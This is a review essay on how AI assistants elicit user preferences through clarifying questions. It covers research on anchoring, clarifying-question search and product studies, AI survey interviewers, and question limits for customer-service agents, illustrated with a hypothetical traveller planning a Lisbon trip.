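The order in which Dana ranks the rooms is still usable, because it is much more reliable than the amounts she gives. The ratios between those amounts are apparently more reliable too. In the product experiment, students with low numbers would pay 1.36 times as much for the rare wine as for the average one, and students with high numbers 1.35 times as much. The difference in dollars was far less stable, at about $3 for the first group and $10 for the second. If an assistant works out how many euros a river view is worth to Dana by subtracting one of her answers from another, the result will therefore still depend on the assistant's arbitrary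 opening figure.

People also look more sensitive to relevant details when they answer related questions in a single conversation. Ariely and colleagues describe a study by Frederick and Fischhoff in which people priced small and large quantities of ordinary goods such as toilet paper. When the same person priced both, the gap between the two prices was 2.5 times as large as when different people priced one each. Someone who sees both quantities knows that the larger one should cost more. Similarly, Dana may say a view is worth 30 euros to her when the assistant shows her rooms with and without one, but hardly notice its absence when she sees a single room on its own.

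### Good and poor questions during a search

A poor question can also affect how people respond to the next one. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues tested this with web search, before the current generation of language models. They had no system that could reliably write questions of a chosen quality, so two experts wrote the questions by hand and pilot users rated them independently.

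Most of the study's 89 online participants were native English speakers. They worked on tasks such as gathering information about Bellevue, a city in Washington state. For that task, a good question asked which Bellevue they were interested in and listed several, while a poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. One group searched without being asked any questions. The others saw a new question after every query or answer, which they could ignore. These questions came in a random sequence of good, middling and poor ones. If participants clicked an answer, the system added it to their query.

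People clicked an answer to 63% of the good questions and 26% of the poor ones. They were more willing to engage with a poor question if a better one had come just before it. The previous question also went together with differences in how they used the search results:

| Previous question, then current one | Time on results page | Results saved | Relevant results saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, then good | 18 seconds | 0.77 | 0.32 |
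| Good, then good | 31 seconds | 1.48 | 0.65 |
| Poor, then poor | 30 seconds | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Good, then poor | 37 seconds | 1.60 | 0.66 |
| No questions | 47 seconds | 1.98 | 1.02 |

People benefited about half as much from a good question when it followed a poor one. Anyone who had clicked an answer about the hospital was now searching with a worse query, so the smaller benefit may have little to do with mood or trust. The figures also vary widely between searches, and Zou and colleagues mark differences as significant only in comparison with the group that saw no questions, so the results don't establish that one order is better than another.

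They conclude that over a whole search session, a later good question partly repairs the damage from an earlier poor one, but the recovery was small. People who saw a poor question followed at some point by a good one saved 5.9 results, compared with 4.9 when another poor one followed. However, the number of relevant results they saved barely differed (2.64 against 2.61), and neither did their satisfaction (3.04 out of 5 against 2.97).

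People saved fewer results in sessions that had a good question before a poor one than in sessions with the reverse order, but those sessions scored higher on satisfaction (3.28). A bad first impression may explain the difference in satisfaction, but some sessions belong to both groups, since a session can go from poor questions to good ones and back to poor.

People who saw no questions were as satisfied (3.33) as those who saw one good question after another. They saved fewer relevant results per session (1.9 versus 2.8) but finished sooner (67 seconds versus 123). Zou and colleagues improved both performance and satisfaction by showing only the good questions, which also took less time than always asking. Their measures cover the search but not whether people's answers were true. Experiments on product search did measure wrong answers.

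### Reversing the order for a single user

Surveys detect order effects by comparing groups that were asked the same questions in different orders. Dana has only one conversation, so nobody sees how she would have answered if the questions had come in a different order.

An assistant with many users can still run the survey researcher's experiment. Suppose it first asks half of them about a room at 90 euros and the other half about one at 150. If the limits they then state average 110 and 130, its designers learn that the higher opening figure raises answers by 20 euros on average. That average doesn't tell the assistant how much to subtract from the 130 that Dana stated after hearing 150. If her budget is fixed, the opening figure didn't change her answer at all, but if she had no idea what to pay, it may have raised her answer by 50 euros. There is also no good way to find out which kind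 of person she is. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) bases the conclusion in its title on more than 50,000 anchored estimates.

Randomising the question order does not protect Dana either. It turns a bias shared by all users into random error that varies from user to user. This helps anyone studying the average answer, but the order each user sees still shifts that user's answers.

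The assistant could instead ask Dana twice, starting from 150 the first time and from 90 the second. If she says 130 and then 95, the assistant learns that she has no firm limit between those figures, and it can choose within that range on other grounds, such as whether the hotel has a lift. If she says 130 both times, the assistant learns much less. She may have a firm limit, or she may be sticking to what she said five minutes ago, as the students did when they priced the noises.

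Repeating a question works better when people don't recognise it, as in Clayton and colleagues' conjoint experiments, which showed the same pair of options again with their positions swapped. Such a repeat can expose slips and a habit of picking the option on the left, but it can't restore the state of mind people were in before they first saw the pair.

It is easier to keep the assistant's price out of Dana's first answer than to remove its influence later. The assistant can ask what she wants to spend before it mentions a price, and accept a range. Asking what she paid for her last trip is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In their third experiment, Yoon and colleagues had some people recall what they had paid for similar products, and the random number still influenced the prices they gave.

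## Product search by yes/no questions: wrong answers that lead to more questions

Nobody can check whether Dana's stated budget is correct, because there is no record of her real one. Product search researchers have avoided this problem by telling people what to look for. If the product page lists a pan as steel and someone answers "no" to a question about steel, the answer is wrong.

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) used this method in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, an early test of whether people can answer a questioning system correctly. Until then, researchers had mostly tested such systems on simulated users, programs that answered every question correctly. The study predates today's assistants and its questions were cruder than theirs, but researchers still cite it for how many questions people will tolerate.

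### Halving the list

Participants chose a category of Amazon products they knew well, and the system assigned them a random product from it. They read its title and description, looked at a picture, and could ask for a different product if this one was unfamiliar. The description then disappeared. The system asked questions like "Is [feature] relevant to the product you are looking for?", which participants answered with "yes", "no" or "not sure". After each answer, they saw the next question and pictures of the sixteen products the system now ranked highest. They could stop at any time.

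The system chose its questions with an algorithm from *Learning to Ask* (Zou and Kanoulas, 2019). The algorithm gives every product a probability of being the target. For each feature, it adds up the probabilities of the products whose text mentions that feature and compares the total with the total for the other products. A feature that splits the probability 52 to 48 makes a better question than one that splits it 80 to 20, because either answer then eliminates about half of the remaining probability. If every answer halved the candidates exactly, 13 correct answers would identify one product among the 8,192 in Zou and Kanoulas's home and kitchen collection.

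The algorithm updates the probabilities by, in effect, giving each product a point for every answer that fits it. Suppose there are eight towels, one for each combination of cotton or polyester, blue or white, and striped or plain, and the target is cotton, blue and striped. If the participant wrongly says no to cotton but answers the other two questions correctly, the blue striped polyester towel has three points and the target has two, tied with two others. The participant must then correctly answer at least two more questions about features that distinguish the target from the polyester one to put the target ahead.

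Zou and Kanoulas simulated wrong answers in searches of their home and kitchen products. When every answer was correct, the target was among the top five products after ten questions in 81% of cases. When 10% of the answers were wrong, this fell to 51%, and asking twenty questions raised it only to 75%. When 40% were wrong, it stayed at about 5% whether the system asked five questions or twenty.

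### True answers and people's own answers

Zou and colleagues tested people under two conditions. In one, with 53 people, the system updated its ranking with the true answer from the product description, even when people answered wrongly. In the other, with 48 different people, it used the answers they gave.

| | System used true answers | System used people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per product (average) | 11.4 | 21 |
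| Questions answered per product (median) | 7 | 14 |
| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| "Not sure" answers | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

The first condition is a best case, because the product would rise up the list even if someone answered "no" to everything. When mistakes could mislead the system, people answered nearly twice as many questions, even though a smaller share of their answers was wrong. Zou and colleagues think people kept going because they wanted to find the product, while their wrong answers kept it off the screen. The questions probably got worse too, because once the system has wrongly concluded that the towel isn't cotton, it may ask about features that only polyester towels have.

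The extra questions also give people more chances to make mistakes. At an error rate of 12.2%, every eight further questions produce about one more wrong answer, which can mislead the system again and lead to still more questions. This can happen even if people answer the last question as carefully as the first. Most answers were correct, so the system should usually find the product eventually, but many people gave up before it did.

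Tiredness could make this loop worse by driving people away, as the table suggests it did, or by making those who stay answer less carefully, which would raise the error rate.

Zou and colleagues do not say that they assigned people to the two conditions at random, so the groups may have differed in patience or skill. The study was also smaller than the reported 1,025 and 1,833 "conversations" suggest. The averages imply that these were single questions with their answers, which would mean only about 90 searches in each condition. The 14% and 34% who stopped because they were tired were about 7 and 16 people, though chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large between similar groups.

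People who gave their own answers took about six seconds per question, so an average search involved just over two minutes of answering. "Impatient" may be a better word than "tired" for people after so short a time, especially if the pictures on the screen are not getting any closer to what they want.

### An error rate that stayed level

Zou and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers fluctuated but stayed at about the same level throughout the conversation. It should have risen if tired people answered less carefully, so this result counts against the idea that more questions make each answer worse, at least for quick yes/no questions.

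The error rate varied between people, somewhat less between products, and much more between questions. For a few questions, people almost always gave the wrong answer. Carelessness can't explain this, because someone who guesses between yes and no is wrong only half the time.

A better explanation is that people judged relevance differently from how the system scored it. The system counted a feature as relevant only if the product's text mentioned it. If the page for a bath towel never uses the word "bathroom", the system would count "yes" as a wrong answer to "Is bathroom relevant to the product you are looking for?" Zou and Kanoulas acknowledge that a feature can be related to a product even if the description doesn't mention it. So some of the 12 to 17% of wrong answers were probably sensible replies to bad questions. Asking such a question again would not help, since a careful person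 would give the same reply.

Response times also suggest that haste was not the main problem. People took an average of 7.1 seconds to give a wrong answer, 6.6 to give a correct one, and 10.8 to answer "not sure".

However, the error rate could have stayed level even though some people were getting careless, if those people left. Suppose that, in the condition where people answered the most questions, the 34% who stopped because they were tired had stayed and guessed between yes and no, while everyone else kept making errors at 12%. The error rate late in the conversation would then have been about 25%, double what it was at the start. In the other condition, where only 14% stopped because they were tired, the same calculation raises the rate from 17% to about 22%.

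Dropout has hidden a similar decline on Stack Exchange, a website where people answer each other's technical questions and the asker can accept one reply as the best. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) reports that answers written later in a session are more likely to be accepted in the combined data, but less likely when sessions of the same length are compared. Both trends can be true because only long sessions have a fourth or fifth answer, and people who write that many tend to do better from the start. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

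*Evidence of Online Performance Deterioration in User Sessions on Reddit* (2016) found that comment quality also fell over a session once sessions were grouped by length. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) reported a similar decline in the time people spend reading posts on Facebook. Comparing sessions of equal length can still mislead, though. If people tend to stop after a poor contribution, the last one in each session will look bad even if nobody was gradually getting worse.

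Zou and colleagues combined searches of all lengths when they plotted errors by position, so their results can't show whether people who stopped early had begun to make more mistakes. They also removed anyone whose answers were right only about half the time or who spent less than three seconds reading the product page. The remaining participants were all "Master Workers", a label Mechanical Turk gives to people with a record of excellent work. These choices make sense for testing a search system, but they exclude many of the people most likely to answer carelessly.

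There are also reasons to take the flat error rate seriously. People were answering from memory after the description disappeared, and their memories should have faded as the questions continued, yet errors did not clearly increase. Impatient people could also quit the search instead of answering carelessly. Survey respondents often have to reach the last page to be paid, so cutting corners is their easiest way to save effort. Dana can quit too, so an assistant that asks her too many questions may get no answer more often than a bad one.

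### Fifteen questions and almost no mistakes

The same group's smaller study had a far lower error rate. In *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (Zou, Chen and Kanoulas, 2020), 21 people searched for 33 assigned products using a similar system that relied on their own answers. They answered an average of 15 questions per product. Of their answers, 1.5% were wrong and 3.5% were "not sure". After ten questions, the target was among the top five products in 85% of the searches that lasted that long.

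This is probably because the researchers also showed people the terms they had extracted from the product's reviews. The system built its questions from such terms, so people had already seen many of the answers it expected. They knew, for instance, that the system associated the towel with bathrooms. The system also discarded the terms that its extraction software rated least reliable, which may have removed some of the confusing questions.

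This contrast suggests that asking clear questions matters more than asking few. People in the smaller study answered more questions than those in the first condition of the larger one, but made less than a tenth as many errors per answer. However, the studies also differed in their products, participants and software, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra information people saw beforehand.

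A later study by some of the same researchers suggests that 1.5% was the exception. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2022), in a paper also called *Learning to Ask*, had 26 people search for 59 assigned products. They answered an average of nine questions, such as what size or brand they would like. They were wrong 12% of the time and "not sure" 11% of the time, close to the figures for people's own answers in the larger 2020 study. More questions still seemed to help. The system scored 1 if it ranked the target first, a half if second, a third if third, and so on. Its average score rose from 0.25 after five questions to 0.38 when people stopped. Part of the gain may arise because people often stop as soon as they see the product.

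### When the preference is the person's own

All three studies could count wrong answers because participants were describing a product that someone else had chosen, rather than expressing their own preferences. In a similar test, Dana would read about a Lisbon hotel and then answer questions about its lift and breakfast. This would test her reading and memory, but not whether she knows what she wants.

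A user should make fewer mistakes about her own settled tastes than about a page she has read once, but a question has no right answer if she has no preference about it.

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) observed how often people lack a ready answer by asking 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Participants received ten questions about their preferences on features such as price, neckline and material. They could answer immediately, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one question, and 44% asked for both kinds of help. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

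The experiment may overstate how often people need help, because it offered help with every question. It may also overstate how well the help worked, because it counted any non-blank reply as a preference. Someone who has just seen three necklines can easily name one without caring which they get. Even so, the experiment shows that a sweater buyer may be unsure because they have not yet formed a preference. The product searches could not show this, because people in them were unsure only when they had forgotten a detail or misunderstood the question.

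Most later studies of clarifying questions with human participants also do not measure whether people report their own wishes accurately. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) found, much like the Bellevue experiment, that good questions help web searchers while middling and poor ones harm them. In *Do Images Clarify?* (Siro, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2025), 73 people answered questions on behalf of someone with an assigned need, such as finding an A-line wedding dress. They strongly preferred questions with pictures, but their answers to text-only questions led to better search results because those answers were longer. The questions users prefer therefore do not always get the most useful answers. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' 2026 experiment did express their own priorities, but there was no product page to check them against.

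Research on assistants still uses the 2020 study's question counts. Saracay and colleagues cite it for the limits in their test, in which an agent asks simulated shoppers at most 20 clarifying questions. But the 2020 averages of 11 and 21 are the numbers of questions that paid participants answered, at a few seconds each, before they found an assigned product or gave up. About half of the participants in the first condition said they were willing to answer between 6 and 10. In the 2022 study, people answered nine on average but said they were willing to answer six.

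People seem to exchange far fewer messages with a commercial assistant. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) observed 40 people in 80 shopping sessions with Rufus, Amazon's assistant. Sessions averaged about two turns, and people often used their messages to state a budget or ask about alternatives. Since people can finish shopping after such a short conversation, 20 questions is a generous limit. However, Rufus didn't ask a series of yes/no questions, so the study doesn't show how many such questions people would have tolerated.

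## AI interviewers: does asking in conversation improve answers

The product search systems accepted "yes", "no" or "not sure" and went on to the next question. An assistant built on a language model can respond to what Dana types, as a human interviewer would. If she asks for "somewhere nice", it can ask what she liked about the last nice place she stayed. This may keep her attentive, since she can see that her answers affect what comes next, but it also gives her more to read and type. Experiments with AI interviewers have found signs of both effects.

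### Two early experiments

Unlike a web form, a human interviewer can encourage people to take a survey seriously. Kim, Lee and Gweon (2019), in *Comparing Data from Chatbot and Web Surveys*, tested whether a scripted chatbot could partly do the same. They gave 117 Korean adolescents 86 rating questions about internet use, either on a web form or in Facebook Messenger, in formal or casual language. The casual version used abbreviations and emojis and cheered people on between sections. To detect satisficing, Kim and colleagues calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a block of questions, from 0 for identical ratings towards 1 as they differed more.

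The casual chatbot's users averaged 0.62, compared with 0.52 for the formal chatbot, 0.53 for the formal web form and 0.50 for the casual web form. The chat format and the casual tone therefore helped only in combination. The chatbot surveys also took longer, averaging about 27 minutes compared with 17.5 for the web surveys.

Varied ratings aren't necessarily accurate, though. Random taps vary too, and Kim and colleagues had no record of what the teenagers did online to check the ratings against. In *Taking the Chat out of Chatbot?*, Sachdeva, Kim and Dennis (2024) tested another chatbot and found that people wrote shorter and poorer reviews for it than on a web form.

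*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring what people want. GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Other participants described their preferences in a short paragraph or, for the articles, labelled ready-made examples. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted each person's judgments from what that person had told it. A prediction of an 80% chance that someone would read an article scored 0.8 if they said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

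GPT-4 usually predicted people's preferences better after asking them questions than after reading their descriptions. Its yes/no questions did better than descriptions on all three subjects, but the study was too small to be sure of the result for the stolen bread. Although 388 people took part, only 20 to 30 used each method on each subject.

People sometimes described their own preferences poorly. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk but later accepted one ending in .edu.

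People also found answering the questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding. Li and colleagues say in their abstract that the questions also took less effort than labelling examples, but their results support this less clearly, because labelling was among the easier tasks.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the questions had changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of "yes" judgments between people GPT-4 had questioned and people who had written descriptions, and saw no shift. This comparison would miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out. If that happened, the predictions could look accurate partly because people were sticking to opinions they had formed five minutes earlier.

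### A follow-up to almost every answer

The most complete test of conversational questions comes from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 1,800 American adults to three versions of a short chat survey. The survey asked about the country's most important problem, the state of the economy, and each person's main news source and job.

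One version had no follow-up questions. In another, a text agent fine-tuned from GPT-3 sorted each typed answer into a category and asked the person to confirm it. In the third, the agent could ask one follow-up per question, either for more detail or, if the reply made no sense, for a clearer answer.

| | No follow-up | Confirm the category | Give more detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 601 | 601 | 601 |
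| Dropped out | 43 (7%) | 64 (10%) | 88 (13%) |
| Average length | 3.1 minutes | 4.1 minutes | 5.9 minutes |

The follow-ups may not have caused all of the extra time and dropouts, because people in the version without them answered several questions by multiple choice, while everyone else had to type.

People gave more detail when the agent asked for it. Coders who did not know which version a person had taken found more specifics and reasons in the answers about national problems and the economy, the only questions for which Barari and colleagues could compare typed answers with and without follow-ups. The follow-ups did not make the answers more relevant or complete, but almost all of the answers were already relevant.

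The added text mostly used the same words as other people's answers, so it added little to what the researchers could learn from the sample as a whole. This overlap matters less to an assistant, which needs to learn about a particular user. Many travellers have a parent with a bad knee, but the assistant still needs to learn that Dana's mother has one.

Barari and colleagues say the agent could generally tell when an answer needed more detail. The experiment hardly tests this, because the agent followed up on at least 96% of answers to each question. An assistant that followed up as often would turn Dana's eight questions into nearly sixteen.

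Among people who stayed, requests for detail worsened ratings of ease, frustration and satisfaction only slightly, by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and confirmation questions had no detectable effect. People who quit never gave a rating, so the true effect is probably larger. Requests for detail raised dropout by 2 to 3 percentage points at the first question but not afterwards. People may have got used to them, or those who disliked them may have left at once.

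Phone users may gain less from the follow-ups. NORC's *Generative AI Can Enhance Survey Interviews*, a summary of the research, reports that the follow-ups made the survey less pleasant for them without improving their answers. But the full paper finds almost no difference between groups on its word-based measures. About two-thirds of the completed interviews came from smartphones.

### Letting a wrong reading stand

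The confirmation questions revealed a different problem. After a person typed an answer, the agent named the category it had chosen and asked whether it was correct. The survey moved on if they said yes, but if they said no, or if the agent had found no category, they generally had to pick one from a list. Three coders later sorted a sample of 100 answers to each question using the same set of categories.

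| Question | Agent's category confirmed by the respondent | Agent's category matched the coders' |
|---|---|---|
| Most important national problem | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is good or bad | 96% | 91% |
| Reasons for that view | 96% | 67% |
| Main source of news | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Coder error may explain part of the gap, because coders see only what respondents typed and can misread what they meant. But it does not easily explain why coders put 10 to 40% of answers under "none of the above", depending on the question, when respondents chose it less than 5% of the time. Barari and colleagues conclude that acquiescence led respondents to confirm categories that did not fit.

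The agent makes agreeing easy by proposing a category for what the person meant, so the person only has to not object. To check the category properly, they would have to compare it with what they meant and with alternatives they haven't seen. If it is roughly right, accepting it is easier, much as people take the first acceptable option in a list.

Saying no was also more work, since it usually brought up a list of 16 to 23 categories. In the filter-question experiments, people said no to avoid follow-up questions. In the NORC experiment, the same wish to save effort would make people say yes, so we can't tell from it whether they were saving effort or tending to agree.

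Suppose the coders were always right, so that of every 100 categories the agent proposed for people's views on the economy, 67 were correct and 33 were wrong. Respondents confirmed 96. Even if those included all 67 correct categories, the other 29 were wrong. A "yes" would then raise the chance that the agent had understood from 67% to only about 70%. A "no" would be far more informative, because respondents in this example reject only wrong categories.

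These errors had little effect on the overall results. The share of people in each category was similar across versions of the survey, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.88. When people rejected the agent's category, they often chose a related one, such as inflation instead of jobs.

An interpretation that is only nearly right can still spoil one person's holiday. If Dana writes that she wants good restaurants nearby, the assistant may ask whether she means a lively neighbourhood. That is close enough, so she says yes, and her mother spends four nights above a bar. The assistant is now less likely to ask again because it has a confirmation on record.

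Current models should misread fewer answers than one based on GPT-3. People would then have fewer wrong readings to accept, but they would be no better at rejecting them. Barari and colleagues suggest showing the agent's category as the suggested choice in a list. Dana would then see "quiet street near restaurants" next to "lively neighbourhood". However, people may leave a suggested choice alone for the same reasons they say yes.

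### Longer interviews by phone and chat

*AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of questions directly. An AI interviewer phoned 104 members of an American survey panel with a questionnaire of 46 or 123 questions, chosen at random. Seventy people picked up, 29 hung up during the introduction, and 30 of the remaining 41 finished. Of those who started the long version, 57% finished, so the completion rate for the short version must have been well above the overall 73%.

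At the end of the call, people rated the two versions about equally. Several days later, a human interviewer reached 24 participants, and those who had taken the short version remembered it more favourably. They also thought the AI had understood them better and sounded more natural, although both groups had spoken to the same system.

Tedium may have affected respondents' whole impression of the interviewer. But the human interviewer also reached some people who had quit partway, and more people probably quit the long version, which could explain why the difference appeared only in the later ratings. With 24 people, the difference is only weak evidence. Leybzon and colleagues did not test whether the long version made answers less accurate.

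In an earlier round of calls, when people said only "liberal", the AI recorded "somewhat liberal" without asking whether they meant that or "very liberal", so it could have recorded some answers wrongly. For the next round, the researchers had it ask which one the person meant. This is better than asking the person to confirm "somewhat liberal", because they have to choose an answer rather than just agree.

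Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, used more open-ended questions. A language model interviewed people in Germany about migration for roughly ten minutes, by voice or typed chat, and they then filled in a standard questionnaire on the same subject. Participants found the interview more motivating and engaging, and a large majority said it captured their views much better. Yet many said they would prefer the standard questionnaire next time.

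This preference was strongest among people who typed their answers, while those who chose to speak strongly preferred the AI interview. Typing is probably the reason, since chat messages shortened much more than spoken replies after about the tenth exchange. If people had run out of things to say about migration, speakers should have run out too. Dana would reach that point in an interview of twenty questions, but not in one of eight.

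These preferences come from 571 of the 1,039 people whom Wuttke and colleagues assigned to an interview. The researchers could not match the interview and survey records of about a quarter of participants, and others quit, especially when they had to use voice. The results therefore leave out people who disliked the interview enough to quit, and the preference for a standard survey might have been stronger with them included.

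People can find a conversation rewarding and still not want another one soon. A survey organisation may need someone's cooperation twice a year, but an assistant may ask questions every day. If its designers rely on ratings collected after each conversation, they may not notice that users are growing reluctant to start the next one.

A newer model won't necessarily ask fewer questions. Wuttke and colleagues wrote their instructions for GPT-4o and tried them with GPT-5 shortly before the study. GPT-5 lost focus and asked so many probing questions that the interviews became far too long, so the researchers went back to GPT-4o.

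### Answering in return for a better result

Tix (2024), in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, studied people who, like Dana, could get a better result by answering well. The 65 participants asked for short documents, including letters to the parents of a school robotics club and divorce papers for a cat. The system asked three follow-up questions, then wrote one document using the answers and another using only the original request. It showed participants the two documents side by side without saying which was which.

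In 71 comparisons, people preferred the document based on their answers 41 times and the one that ignored their answers 25 times, with five ties. Most (59%) disagreed that the questions were annoying, and 84% said they would answer follow-up questions if this led to better results. That condition matters because people preferred the document that ignored their answers in about a third of the comparisons.

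They could also ask for changes to either document. They did so in 36 comparisons, and the preference afterward was 18 to 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Correcting a draft may therefore achieve much of what the questions do.

The answers may not account for all of the original advantage. Tix also instructed the model to include creative, original insights in the document based on them, but gave no such instruction for the other document. The survey also leaves out people who abandoned their request, which happened with 14 of the 89 requests.

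The kind of question also mattered. In a pilot study, users saw little value in questions about simple facts, such as their name, because they could fill these in later. In the main study, the questions were meant to be thought-provoking, and 74% of people said that answering them had made them consider their request in new ways. This is useful if a question reminds Dana of her mother's knee, but she would probably say the same about a question that made her start wanting a river view.

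### Longer answers and truer ones

Some common measures of answer quality give longer answers higher scores. The NORC researchers used one called Shannon entropy, which depends on how many different words an answer contains and how evenly it uses them. An answer of ten different words scores ln 10, or 2.3, and one of twenty different words scores 3.0, regardless of what the words mean.

*Tell Me About Yourself* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) compared a probing chatbot with an ordinary online survey in a study of about 600 people. The researchers measured how informative answers were by adding up a score for the rarity of each word, so every additional word raised the total. They also rated relevance and clarity, which depend less on length.

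Answer length can be a misleading measure, as a Danish experiment shows. In *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours*, Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025) had 50 people play clients preparing to meet a graphic designer. They answered 17 questions from either a conversational AI or an ordinary form, and either typed all their answers or could also choose from options. People who had options gave answers that were on average 63 characters longer than those of people who only typed, probably because the option text counted as part of the answer.

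The AI's answers would be ambiguous here, so the subject stays with the people answering: with the AI, people's answers also scored as clearer, on a scale where complete sentences without serious grammatical errors got full marks. In one version, people chose between options the model had written, so the scores partly reflected the model's grammar. People rated the AI versions as less efficient and less dependable than the forms.

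Some professional designers who saw the system worried that clients would accept the AI's interpretations uncritically. One designer said they would trust an interpretation once the client had approved it. In the NORC experiment, people approved more than nine in ten interpretations, including many that the coders thought were wrong.

Longer answers can still be useful, as they were in Siro and colleagues' search experiment. If the assistant asks Dana one open question about her last trip, she may mention in passing that her mother had to sit out the afternoons, even if the assistant hadn't thought to ask about stairs.

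Of these experiments with language models, only the one by Li and colleagues tested whether people's answers predicted their later judgments. Tix measured whether answers led to a document the user preferred, which is close to what an assistant needs to know. The NORC coders checked how the agent interpreted the answers but not whether the answers were true, though records could in principle have confirmed people's occupations. The phone and migration interviews did not measure accuracy.

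Other research is more encouraging. Wuttke and colleagues cite work by Chopra and Haaland (2023) in which material from AI interviews predicted what people did six months later. This suggests the answers were informative, but not that they were more informative than answers to a form would have been. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment with animated on-screen interviewers, in which those better at dialogue got more accurate answers, regardless of their facial expressions.

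Barari and colleagues cite Schober and Conrad (1997), who found that people misunderstood fewer questions when both they and the interviewer could ask for clarification. In the NORC experiment, only the agent asked follow-up questions. If Dana can ask whether a "full" day means many sights or many hours on foot, she can clear up a misunderstanding that the assistant hasn't detected.

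## Agents with a limited number of questions: what is lost by asking less

Designers can protect users from too many questions by setting a limit, after which the agent has to carry on with what it knows. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) measured what agents lose under such a limit. They gave eight language models 382 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight booking or buying a product that suits a shopper. Another model, GPT-5.5, played a reserved customer who opened with a vague request and gave details only in reply to questions about them.

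The limit applies to optional questions. An agent can still ask for whatever company policy requires, such as proof of identity or a confirmation before it cancels an order.

### The price of a question

A simple count gives useful and pointless questions the same weight. Zhang and colleagues therefore assign every question a burden of 1, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable. A language model rates how easy the question is to read and answer (r, from 0 to 20) and how much the agent needs the answer (v, from 0 to 10). A question gets a low v if the user has already answered it, if the agent could look up the answer, or if the answer would change nothing.

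cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Suppose an assistant asks Dana two questions. The first is whether her mother can manage stairs. The judge gives it 16 for readability and 8 for value, so it counts as 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. The second asks Dana to confirm that she said Lisbon. It scores a perfect 20 for readability but only 1 for value, so it counts as 1 + 0 + 0.9 = 1.9 units. The Lisbon question takes her a second to answer, but it accounts for more than half of the session's 3.3 units.

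| Limit | Questions asked per session | Cost saved | Task reward (out of 100) | Share of the gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 100% | 35.4 | 0% |
| One | 0.84 | 73% | 42.3 | 49% |
| Two | 1.45 | 52% | 45.4 | 71% |
| Three | 1.90 | 36% | 46.6 | 80% |
| No limit | 2.84 | 0% | 49.4 | 100% |

Agents with a limit kept 86 to 94% of the reward they earned without one. These percentages understate what the limits took away, because agents that asked nothing already earned 35.4 points. Asking questions without a limit added only 14 points, and agents limited to one question lost half of that gain. If each task either succeeds or fails, a limit of three questions means one more failure in every 36 tasks, and a limit of one means one more in every 14.

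Questions beyond the third added about 1.8 points of reward per unit of cost, roughly half the average for all questions. Someone who would give up two points to avoid one unit of cost is therefore slightly better off with a limit of three questions. Nobody knows how many users would make that trade, and Zhang and colleagues don't set an exchange rate between reward and cost.

This study counts each message as one "question", however much it asks. Without a limit, agents sent an average of 2.84 messages per session, containing 5.39 separate questions. When limited to one message, they put about two questions in it. Dana's eight questions about Lisbon, including the rating grid, would count as one if the assistant sent them together, and the penalty for them could never exceed 3 units.

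Bundling also helps to explain why limits did so little harm in shopping. With one question, shopping agents kept 93% of what asking gained them, compared with 20 to 35% in the other three kinds of task, because one message could ask about size, colour and price together. Even so, asking too little harmed shoppers more than asking too much. Each shopper's opening request left out about seven requirements, and even agents with no limit learned only 31% of them.

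### Which questions to keep

The models differed far more in how well they asked than in how often. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points over asking nothing, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. If one unit of cost is worth three points of reward, the three most efficient models did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five with a limit of one. Telling agents to ask sparingly, without setting a limit, reduced the cost by only 16%.

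Zhang and colleagues also had agents check each planned question against a memory of what the user had already said. This reduced the cost by another 13% with little loss of reward, mostly by removing questions that the judge considered avoidable. In shopping, however, the agents often wrongly blocked questions about the shopper's wishes because the product page listed the options. A list of available waist sizes, for example, doesn't reveal which size the shopper wears. When three of the models had to give a proper reason for blocking a question, they learned more of the requirements and their reward rose by 5.2 points.

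An assistant planning Dana's trip could easily make the same mistake. Even if it finds that most hotels in Alfama have stairs and no lift, it still has to ask whether stairs matter to her.

### What makes a conversation tiring

Two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations to test whether the cost measure matches what people find burdensome. In half of the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators judged the higher-cost conversation to be more tiring 75% of the time.

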